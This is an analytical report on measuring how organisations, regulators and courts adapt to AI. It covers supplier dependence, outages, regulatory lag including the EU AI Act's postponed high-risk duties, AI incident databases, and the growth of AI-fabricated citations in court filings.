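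The US government's break with Anthropic could show how long it takes to switch AI suppliers. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, according to Business Standard. The most useful record would be a dated count of the workflows each agency had moved to other suppliers. But the count would give trivial and vital workflows equal weight, and agencies ordered to leave would have reason to exaggerate how quickly they had switched.

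The interval between model releases is easier to measure. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 followed in about four months, an average of one release every six weeks. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 84 days after Fable 5.

The time an organisation needs to approve a model, divided by the interval between releases, gives roughly how many releases behind it will be. If testing takes three months and a new model comes out every six weeks, the model is two releases old by the time staff may use it. When the ratio is above 1, the organisation either skips models, shortens its tests or leaves staff tempted to use the newest one without permission. Skipping is often sensible, since an older model may do the job well.

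AI models' release dates are public, but the time companies take to approve the models for production is not. Neither the Census Bureau's regular AI questions nor the quarterly survey of workers covers this. Recording the dates when a company first tested each model and when it approved that model for production would be enough to start a series.

### Outages and a test from Italy

Ordinary outages are shorter than the June withdrawal, but they affect models that people have used for months. On 10 June 2025 a routine system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT failed or slowed for much of the day. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for several hours. A company using Claude as a backup to ChatGPT could have lost both at once.

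The companies' accounts of these incidents give causes, times and error rates, but do not measure how much work customers were unable to do. The outages affected users almost everywhere, so there is no obvious unaffected group for comparison.

After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose.

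A fall of half seems too large to be explained by losing access to ChatGPT alone, since the tool was only four months old at the time. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because some programmers may have returned to their old methods while others found ways to regain access to ChatGPT. Even so, this is the best available design for the question, and researchers could repeat it whenever one country or one supplier's customers lose access.

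An invented example shows how it could measure the loss of a fallback. A support centre normally answers 100 queries an hour, and AI assists with 30 of them. During an outage it answers 88. A similar centre with a different supplier falls from 100 to 98 in the same hours, so the outage itself cost about 10 queries. Staff therefore failed to replace a third of the assisted work:

share not replaced = (12 − 2) / 30 = 33%

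If the same calculation gave 60% a year later, and AI still assisted with 30 queries an hour, staff would have become less able to work without it, even though adoption and intensity of use had not changed.

### How financial regulators count suppliers

Financial authorities have done the most to measure reliance on technology suppliers, because one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks at once. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. For three AI suppliers with 40%, 35% and 25% of a market, it is 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450. If the two largest both depend on the same network company, a regulator concerned about outages should count them as one, which raises the index to 75² + 25² = 6,250 even if no customer has changed supplier.

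The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators across the major economies. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) discusses indicators of how critical a service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily a firm could replace them. The report also found that most monitoring of AI adoption was at an early stage and that authorities lacked common definitions.

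In a 2024 survey of firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions. These figures are a useful start, but two surveys cannot establish a trend, and counting mentions gives the supplier of a minor tool the same weight as the supplier of a fraud detector.

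The European Union's registers come closest to recording whether firms have a fallback. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical functions, a firm must record how easily the supplier could be replaced, whether an exit plan exists and what would happen if the service stopped. Regulators used the first registers to name 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is AI models.

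The register has no service category for AI. A bank that uses a model through a cloud provider may record only a cloud contract, so a regulator would have to work out which entries involve AI before it could track AI use over time. Firms also judge for themselves how easily they could replace a provider, and few have tested those judgments.

### Electricity and the cost of an interruption

Electricity is a good analogue for the cost of AI interruptions. Energy economists estimate the value of lost load, the amount customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of power. A 2013 study for the British government and the energy regulator put it at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times the wholesale price. The same is likely to be true of AI where dependence is high. A company's AI bill could be small compared with its loss in an outage, and spending data would then be least useful as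 a warning where outages would do the most harm.

The analogy with power outages is weaker when it comes to switching providers, because most customers have no second grid, while a company that loses one chatbot can often use another. Internet outages are a closer comparison, because a business can buy two connections and discover only during a failure that both run through the same cable.

Power companies can learn from a long record of past interruptions. For AI, none of the usage, spending or concentration series has yet preceded a measured loss of work, so forecasters cannot calculate how often these series give correct warnings or false alarms. A company can still test itself by switching the AI off for a morning and timing the work. The test would show when the company lost its ability to work without AI, before a supplier's failure revealed it.

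## How long laws and standards take to follow a technology

Surveys, billing records and usage logs show when people began using AI. To measure an adaptation gap, a researcher must also date the matching rule, which is hard because years can separate a law's passage, the date it takes effect and its first enforcement. The technology has no single arrival date either, so two careful researchers can study the same law and report lags that differ by decades.

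### One phone ban, several lags

In 2001 New York became the first American state to ban drivers from talking on a handheld phone. The ban took effect on 1 November, and police gave warnings for a month before they began writing tickets. The table shows the lag from four possible starting points to the New York ban and to about 2023, when roughly half the states had a similar one.

| Clock starts at | Years to New York's ban (2001) | Years to a ban in half the states (about 2023) |
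|---|---|---|
| First call on a handheld mobile phone, 1973 | 28 | 50 |
| First American commercial network, 1983 | 18 | 40 |
| One subscription for every ten Americans, 1995 | 6 | 28 |
| Study linking phone calls to crashes, 1997 | 4 | 26 |

A 1997 study by Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani in Toronto found that drivers were about four times as likely to crash while using a phone. The regulatory lag, counted from a stated level of use or a documented harm, was four to six years in New York and more than 25 years in the median state. Counting from 1973 mostly measures how long phones took to become affordable.

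Kołacz and Quintavalla (2018), in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, argue that lawmakers have a reason to change the law only once a technology disturbs society, though a foreseen harm can count as a disturbance. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1439 and Britain's first copyright statute came in 1710, but they attribute part of that delay to the slow distribution of books and the difficulty of making money from them. Their argument favours measuring the delay from the first documented harm or credible warning. Warnings are hard to date, though, because somebody usually foresees harm from a new technology almost as soon as it appears.

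The end of a lag is as uncertain as its start, because a law can take effect without lastingly changing what people do. Anne McCartt and Lori Geary of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed New York drivers before and after the state's 2001 ban on holding a phone while driving. The share holding a phone fell from 2.3% to 1.1% in the first few months, but by March 2003, sixteen months after the ban, it was back at 2.1%.

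### Older rules, early and late

Ogburn illustrated cultural lag with compensation for industrial accidents. He measured the lag from about 1870, when American factories were filling with dangerous machinery, to the compensation laws of the 1910s. Before those laws, injured workers could sue for negligence, but according to Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change*, they could sue only the individual at fault, typically a fellow worker who could rarely pay much. The new laws made employers pay regardless of who was at fault.

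The economic historian Price Fishback's dates for each state's workers' compensation law show a long delay followed by rapid adoption. New York passed the first general law in 1910, and passed another in 1913 after the state's highest court struck down the first. Nine more states acted in 1911. By 1921, 42 of the 48 states had a law, though Mississippi did not pass one until 1948. Counting from 1870, the first law took 40 years and the next 41 took another 11. The laws spread quickly partly because employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain from them. Extrapolating in 1909 from four decades of inaction would have badly underestimated how fast they would spread.

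Electrical safety rules came early by some measures. New York's fire insurers drew up wiring rules at about the time the Pearl Street power station opened in 1882, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories, so the lag would be negative if measured from the date they reached 10%. But the code was only a model that bound builders where a city, state or insurer required it, and the dates of those requirements are scattered through local records.

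Computer-crime and data-protection laws also preceded the public internet. The German state of Hesse passed a data-protection law in 1970, Florida passed a computer-crime law in 1978, and Congress created federal offences in 1984 and 1986, about a decade before the internet opened to commercial traffic. Lawmakers wrote these laws with large central computers in mind, and the wording became outdated. The European Union adopted a data-protection directive in 1995, proposed its replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation, in 2012, and began applying it in May 2018. In the United States, the Supreme Court did not settle what the 1986 law meant by exceeding "authorized access" until 2021, 35 years after the law passed. Until then, people could not be sure whether some ordinary uses of a website were crimes.

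### How laws spread between states

Once one state has acted, the time others take to follow is easier to measure. In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), Jack Walker traced 88 programmes, such as licensing schemes and welfare services, across the 48 contiguous states.

| Average years for a programme to spread | 1870–1899 | 1900–1929 | 1930–1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To every state that adopted it | 52.3 | 39.6 | 25.6 |
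| To the first twenty states | 22.9 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

The time for full diffusion halved, but the time to reach twenty states fell by only a fifth. Walker concluded that pioneering states were about as quick early in the century as in the 1960s, and that the laggards had sped up. He attributed this partly to federal grants and the growing professionalism of state officials. He counted five national associations of state officials before 1900 and at least 86 by 1966.

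Some of the fall appears only because the data end in 1966 and leave out states that had not yet adopted a programme. A programme from the 1880s had about eighty years to reach the slowest state, but one that began in 1950 had at most sixteen. Walker thought this explained a small part of the difference between the two rows. It may explain more, since no programme begun after 1930 could have shown a spread longer than 36 years. The figures for the first twenty states are less affected and are the better guide.

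In Walker's account, officials decide by analogy, looking for a similar state, usually nearby, that has already tried a policy. In the 1940s, New Jersey's governor wanted more time to study a fair-employment law but felt he could not wait once New York had passed one. Missouri's teachers' association compared school funding with Arkansas and Oklahoma, not with its richer neighbour Illinois. If this is right, laws in each region's leading state should be an early sign of what the rest will do.

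Later work has weakened that idea. Gray (1973) studied laws on education, welfare and civil rights and found that how readily a state innovated depended on the issue and the period. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. California was most often among the first to adopt, but Connecticut was also near the top, Texas and Florida were in the middle, and neither income nor population predicted which states would go first. California is therefore a reasonable place to look for early AI laws, but its laws don't reliably predict what other states will pass.

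Their study also shows that diffusion has sped up. The chance that a state without a given policy would adopt it in the next year rose from 3% in the early decades to 5% recently. At a constant 3%, a state would take about 23 years to reach an even chance of having adopted a policy, and at a constant 5% it would take 13.5 years. The calculation follows a policy only until its last recorded adoption and drops policies with fewer than five adopters, so it overstates the speed of all diffusion. A second comparison, limited to policies with at least ten years of data, also shows a speed-up.

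Nearly all of the speed-up came from laws that reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years. The share of laws that reached more than 20 states in that time did not change. Party politics is a likely reason. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had adopted it. In the 2010s, for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, the best predictor was whether other states controlled by the same party had adopted it. Fast early adoption is now a weaker sign that a law will reach most of the country.

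The same measures can be applied to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. The word came into use in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. Virginia's ban on sharing pornographic deepfakes without consent took effect in July 2019, and Texas's ban on deceptive videos before elections followed that September. About twenty states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2024, five years after Texas's, compared with an average of 18.4 years in Walker's last period. Texas and California were both early adopters, so party differences did not delay the first laws.

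How quickly legislatures pass laws on one alarming subject is poor evidence of how quickly they will pass AI laws in general. *Policy Diffusion Speed*, a replication study using the database from which DellaVigna and Kim took most of their policies, found that the effect of an issue's prominence on how fast laws spread varied a lot between the database's collections of laws. Passing a law does not close the gap either. In October 2024, about two weeks after California's governor signed a new law on election deepfakes, a federal judge blocked most of it. Congress passed a law on intimate deepfakes in May 2025 but gave online platforms another year to set up a removal process, so that requirement took effect about eight and a half years after the first well-known harm.

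### How long agencies take

Legislatures often leave the details to an agency, which adds another delay. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to develop the workplace safety standards it issued between 1981 and 2010, with times ranging from 15 months to 19 years. These figures come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A quarter of the standards took ten years or more, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, which covered a Senate hearing. Experts and officials blamed extra procedural steps, changing priorities and strict review by the courts.

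Legal scholars call the slowing of rulemaking "ossification" and have long treated it as a general feature of the federal government. Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee challenged that belief in 2012 with data on 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They found some slowing, as the department finished about 80% of its proposals within 200 days through 1975 and about 40% afterwards. But it still finished most within a year and the vast majority within two, and it did not abandon proposals more often than before. They judged the evidence for a serious or widespread problem mixed and fairly weak.

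Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees counted only the time from the published proposal to the final rule, and that most of the work comes before the proposal. An earlier study of ninety Environmental Protection Agency air-pollution rules, by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, had found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. If the Interior Department's rules followed the same ratio, two years after the proposal would mean more than seven in total. This is a loose extrapolation, because an air-pollution standard needs far more preparation than many of the rules in the Yackees' data.

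His other criticism is stronger. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, most of them uncontroversial, and Pierce argues that ossification is a problem of the hundred or so with large economic effects. He concedes that nobody had measured how long such rules take in total in a large enough sample. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) makes a related point against his side, that a single slow rule cannot show what slowed it. The two positions are compatible, since routine rules can move quickly while contested ones move slowly. A rule about AI in hiring or medicine would almost certainly be contested, so OSHA's seven years is probably a better guide to it than the Interior Department's one or two. Evidence on state agencies is even scarcer. Yackee and Yackee (2025) note in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* that researchers have rarely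 tested the claim there, and they surveyed 1,460 agency leaders to do so.

### The EU AI Act and its missing standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The Act, which applies in stages, bans a few uses of AI and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

| Stage | Date | Years from the proposal | Years from ChatGPT's release |
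|---|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| High-risk duties, original date | August 2026 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| High-risk duties, new date | December 2027 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, new date | August 2028 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

The lag is a little shorter when counted from 10% use. The share of EU firms using AI passed 10% between Eurostat's 2023 and 2024 surveys. If that happened around the start of 2024, the high-risk duties would have taken effect about two and a half years later under the original timetable, and will take effect almost four years later under the new one.

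Sources differ on when the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that changed the dates, was adopted. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives 29 June 2026. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 8 July in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), probably because it counts a different step. Both say the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

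The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and a standard would specify which tests to run and what to record. Without one, the company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and regulators may disagree.

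The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. A forecaster watching the committees would have had almost seven months' notice of the proposal and fifteen months' notice of the change in the law. This is a single case, but late standards look like a promising leading indicator of late rules, since the deadlines are public and a missed one is easy to verify. Standards may be worth watching again because the amendment tells the Commission to ask for unified ones that cover both the AI Act and older product-safety law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These would save companies work, but the new request also gives the committees more to finish before August 2028.

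Even after the new dates, the rules will not cover every system in use. High-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless their makers change them substantially, according to Orrick, and Cooley adds that a company can keep selling units of the same model. A recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years if its design stayed the same. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

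The same amendment also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment entered into force. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office both kept their original date of August 2026. Because the timing varies by provision, a single figure for the EU's lag on AI would be misleading.

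### What a measured lag leaves out

Timelines of new laws leave out existing laws, which apply to a new technology from its first day. Between 1984 and a 2012 GAO report, OSHA issued no emergency standards because it had difficulty gathering the evidence the statute requires. For urgent hazards it relied instead on existing standards and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised dangers. In 2009 it cited a large retailer under that duty after holiday crowds had crushed a worker to death. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada, under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic also rested on existing export controls.

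This is a good reason to distrust any claim that AI is "unregulated", but it does not show that existing law is adequate. Negligence law applied to factory workers from the start, yet Ogburn complained that it left most of them without proper compensation. A useful measure has to specify which protection is missing.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science, technology and law at Harvard, rejects the idea that law trails technology. She argues that the two shape each other from the beginning, because law helps decide which technologies people build and who controls them. Mobile phones fit her view well, since American companies needed federal licences for radio frequencies before they could sell calls. Her objection is persuasive against any general race between law and technology. It matters less for a narrow measurement, such as the time from the 1997 crash study to a ban on handheld phones,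 which requires only that both events have dates.

Delay can also be deliberate. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that federal agencies time their rules to weaken political oversight, rushing to finalise them when Congress, the president and the courts are favourable and delaying them otherwise. The EU openly postponed its duties for high-risk AI and gave its reasons. In both cases the lag reflects choice as well as limited capacity, so a forecaster who treats every delay as a failure to keep up will misjudge how quickly the institution could act if it wanted to.

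Counts of laws also miss rules that governments impose without legislation. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order against Anthropic came the same month, and OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A timeline of binding rules would show that the United States still had no model licensing, although developers were already acting as if a rule existed.

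### Whether a lag has predicted harm

Walker, DellaVigna and Kim, the GAO and the Yackees all measured time, but none of them tested whether a longer delay led to more harm. The closest thing to an estimate of that harm is for silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs of miners and construction workers. According to 2012 testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, a new limit would arrive in 2015 at the earliest, 41 years after the process began. OSHA had estimated that the limit recommended in 1974 would prevent 60 deaths a year. Over 41 years that comes to 2,460 deaths, the "nearly 2500" cited in the testimony.

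That sum estimates the harm from a delay after the event and does not predict anything. It also assumes that the yearly toll stayed the same for four decades and that a rule would have saved lives at once, although silica disease takes years to develop. When OSHA issued the rule in March 2016, it estimated that the rule would save more than 600 lives a year, ten times the earlier estimate. An indicator built on such figures would have a very wide margin of error.

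There is better evidence that a missing rule can be deadly. Steamboat boilers often exploded in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1852 Congress created a board of inspectors that could set rules for boilers and license their operators. Within five years explosions had fallen by 80%, according to Pierce, who takes the case from the historian Jerry Mashaw. But this is one success, and Pierce chose it to argue for faster rulemaking. It shows what the rules achieved, but not whether the length of the delay could have predicted the number of explosions, which a forecaster would need to know.

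Comparing lags across technologies could even wrongly suggest that slower regulation is safer, because lawmakers act faster after serious harm. An explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year. In a data set of such cases, the shortest lags would tend to follow the worst disasters.

The time a rule takes to follow a technology cannot give early warning, because nobody knows how long it is until the rule arrives. A forecaster would have to count the years since a technology passed some level of use without a matching rule, and choose in advance how many years count as an alarm. This method could be tested on past data from American states, about half of which banned handheld phone use while driving between 2001 and 2023. A researcher could count each state's years without a ban, starting from 1997,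 and check whether longer gaps preceded more crashes involving phones. However, police records of phone use are poor, and states with different laws also have different roads, which could affect crash rates.

The EU postponement has created a similar test for AI. From August 2026 to December 2027, companies there can use AI to screen job applicants without the high-risk duties in the original Act, while chatbots must already meet their transparency duties. Researchers could compare complaints to regulators about the two kinds of system over those sixteen months. However, the number of complaints would partly depend on how many people know they are dealing with an AI system, and people are less likely to know this with a recruitment filter than with a chatbot.

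## Incident reports, repeated failures and the race to patch software

If a missing rule causes harm, the harm should show up in incident records. Several organisations publish collections of AI incidents. Two of these, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), have grown quickly. Neither records how much people use AI, so the growth alone cannot show whether AI is failing more often.

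### What the databases count

Volunteers submit news reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors give each separate event an ID number and attach every report about it. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

The OECD uses software to find AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out the events in which AI caused harm or could have done so. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, after averaging more than 300 in the months before. At 300 a month, the yearly total would be 3,600, about ten times the AIID's total for 2025, so the apparent size of the problem depends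 heavily on which count is used.

Changes from one quarter to the next are also hard to interpret. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July. The ID numbers imply 109 for the three months in between. The jump from 109 to 148 is not a clear warning, because Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from working through older news and that the batch includes a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* cautions that totals for past years also keep changing. The OECD changed its detection method in November 2024, which makes its longer trend doubtful too.

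Even a perfectly kept count would combine three things:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone records

If AI use doubled in a year, the share of failures that reach the news rose from 10% to 12%, and failures per use fell by 35%, the number of reported incidents would rise by 56% (2 × 1.2 × 0.65 = 1.56). That is almost exactly the AIID's rise for 2025, so the count could have grown that much while AI became more reliable. Other combinations, including ones in which AI became less reliable, fit equally well.

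The mix of incidents has also changed. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share caused intentionally has risen. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. In voice-cloning fraud, the software works as the fraudster wants, so better models would not reduce such incidents and might increase them.

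### Two better measures

Dividing by use removes the first of the three factors:

incident rate = incidents in a period ÷ units of use in the same period

A unit of use could be a conversation, a court filing or an hour of assisted work, as long as it stays the same. Recurrence, the repetition of a type of failure that had already been publicly documented, can be measured as a share:

recurrence share = incidents of an already documented type ÷ all incidents

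The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents of an already documented type | 5 | 21 |
| Incidents per million uses | 20 | 10 |
| Recurrence share | 25% | 70% |
| Repeats per million uses | 5 | 7 |

Total incidents rose by half, but incidents per use fell by half, which is good news about the technology. However, failures that users had been warned about became more common per use, which suggests that institutions did not learn from the warnings as they should have.

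The recurrence share also has flaws. It tends to rise over time because the list of documented failure types only grows. It also depends on how broadly the types are defined. If "AI gave wrong information" is one type, nearly every incident is a repeat. Repeats per unit of use avoid the upward drift, so forecasters should prefer that measure and fix the list of types in advance. Neither database can supply it, because neither records use. According to an August 2026 post on the AI Incident Database blog, though, incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent recurrence.

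### Invented legal citations

The best record of a repeated AI failure comes from the courts. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a language model asked for citations sometimes produces a case name, volume number and quotation for a decision that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six such cases. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

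The story was reported around the world. Simon Willison wrote at the time that he hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that hope naive.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began a database of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out invented material that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. The totals in the next table come from snapshots of the database on different dates.

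| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. Only two of those 1,240 cases date from *Mata* or earlier, so the recurrence share is more than 99%. That share is trivial when only one type of failure is counted. The number of repeats per filing would be much more informative.

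Better detection may account for some of the growth, but it is unlikely to account for all of a fourteenfold rise in American cases between 2024 and 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that if people had merely become better at finding cases, they would also have found many more from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a judge who has read about *Mata* will check a suspicious citation in a new brief, but hardly anyone goes back to check briefs from 2023.

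### Whether the growth has stopped

The number of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings appears to be falling in 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin, the researcher tracking the cases, attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

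The apparent decline in the third quarter of 2026 may be partly due to cases not yet added to the database. In mid-December 2025 the database held 690 cases. Subtracting the quarterly figures above from the November 2026 total leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Even if courts issued 75 of those in the last two weeks of December, the database was missing about 180 decisions that already existed in mid-December, roughly a fifth of the true total. If the third quarter of 2026 is also missing a fifth, its real figure is about 470 and the decline disappears. The third-quarter count is probably more complete than that, since two months have passed since the quarter ended and the searches are better organised, so a modest fall is likely but unproven.

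A separate British list of confirmed and suspected cases of AI-hallucinated or false citations grew from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the free default at the time, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fake. The share fell to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Later models also put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to check. The test stops at the end of 2025, so Charlotin's explanation could still be right if the 2026 models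 are better.

Fewer invented cases could also mean that the errors have become harder to see. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations credited to real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who responded to complaints about fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks and leaving the false descriptions of the cases in place.

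### Incidents per filing

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) counts about 955 documented AI hallucinations among some 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or 2.4 per 100,000. Clio sells software to lawyers, so it has an interest in a low number. More importantly, most of those cases involved no AI, so the rate greatly understates the risk in a filing drafted with a chatbot.

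Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% after it. Their number rose from about 4,150 a quarter to 6,420, while cases brought by lawyers fell slightly. Compared with complaints from before ChatGPT, a measure of AI-like writing flagged a net 13.9% of the recent complaints that litigants had written freely instead of on a court form. The study cannot prove that AI caused the surge, but the timing fits, since the trend was nearly flat before ChatGPT's release and steepened afterwards. Courts dismissed 61% of the flagged complaints and 54% of the others.

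According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara County, California, that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the county's 2026 complaints depending on its settings, so an incident rate based on it would vary almost tenfold with no change in the number of fakes. To address this, the researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI had almost certainly been used, and on filings from before ChatGPT.

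These estimates help explain the rise in cases. AI use in American filings grew a great deal between 2024 and 2025, but nothing suggests that it grew fourteenfold. The rest of the rise in cases must come from more failures per filing, judges and opponents becoming more alert, or the database having started to collect cases in April 2025. Courts could separate these causes by checking a random sample of filings each quarter, but none appears to do so.

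### Whether sanctions worked

Judges have mostly relied on powers they already had. Federal rules required lawyers to stand behind their filings long before ChatGPT. A dated list of rules would therefore show no adaptation gap, even though most offices had no practice equivalent to checking a chatbot's output.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that no generative AI was used or that a person had checked its output, but decided that existing rules were enough. In February 2026, in *Fletcher*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, filed in an appeal against an earlier sanction. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". In another case, a federal judge barred a lawyer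 from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. By October 2026, Texas and California had proposed rules that would make filers explicitly responsible for their citations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

The growth in cases after *Mata* is the clearest evidence that fines and bad publicity did not stop the practice. Liu and colleagues quote judges who raised penalties because milder ones had failed to deter. But Langham's figures suggest that courts have become less likely to impose a penalty once they notice a fake.

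| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| With a fine or other monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral to a disciplinary body | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |
| Involving a lawyer | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |

The share of cases with a fine has halved, though some of the 2026 cases may still be waiting for one. That decline doesn't fit Langham's reading of these numbers as a crackdown, although some large individual penalties do.

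The last row allows a rough test of whether sanctions deter AI mistakes. Lawyers risk their licences and reputations, while people without a lawyer risk much less. New York judges, for example, had not been imposing big fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If sanctions worked, lawyers' share of cases should shrink, but it barely changed, going from 40% to 38%. The comparison is crude because the amount of AI use in each group also changed, and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without sanctions.

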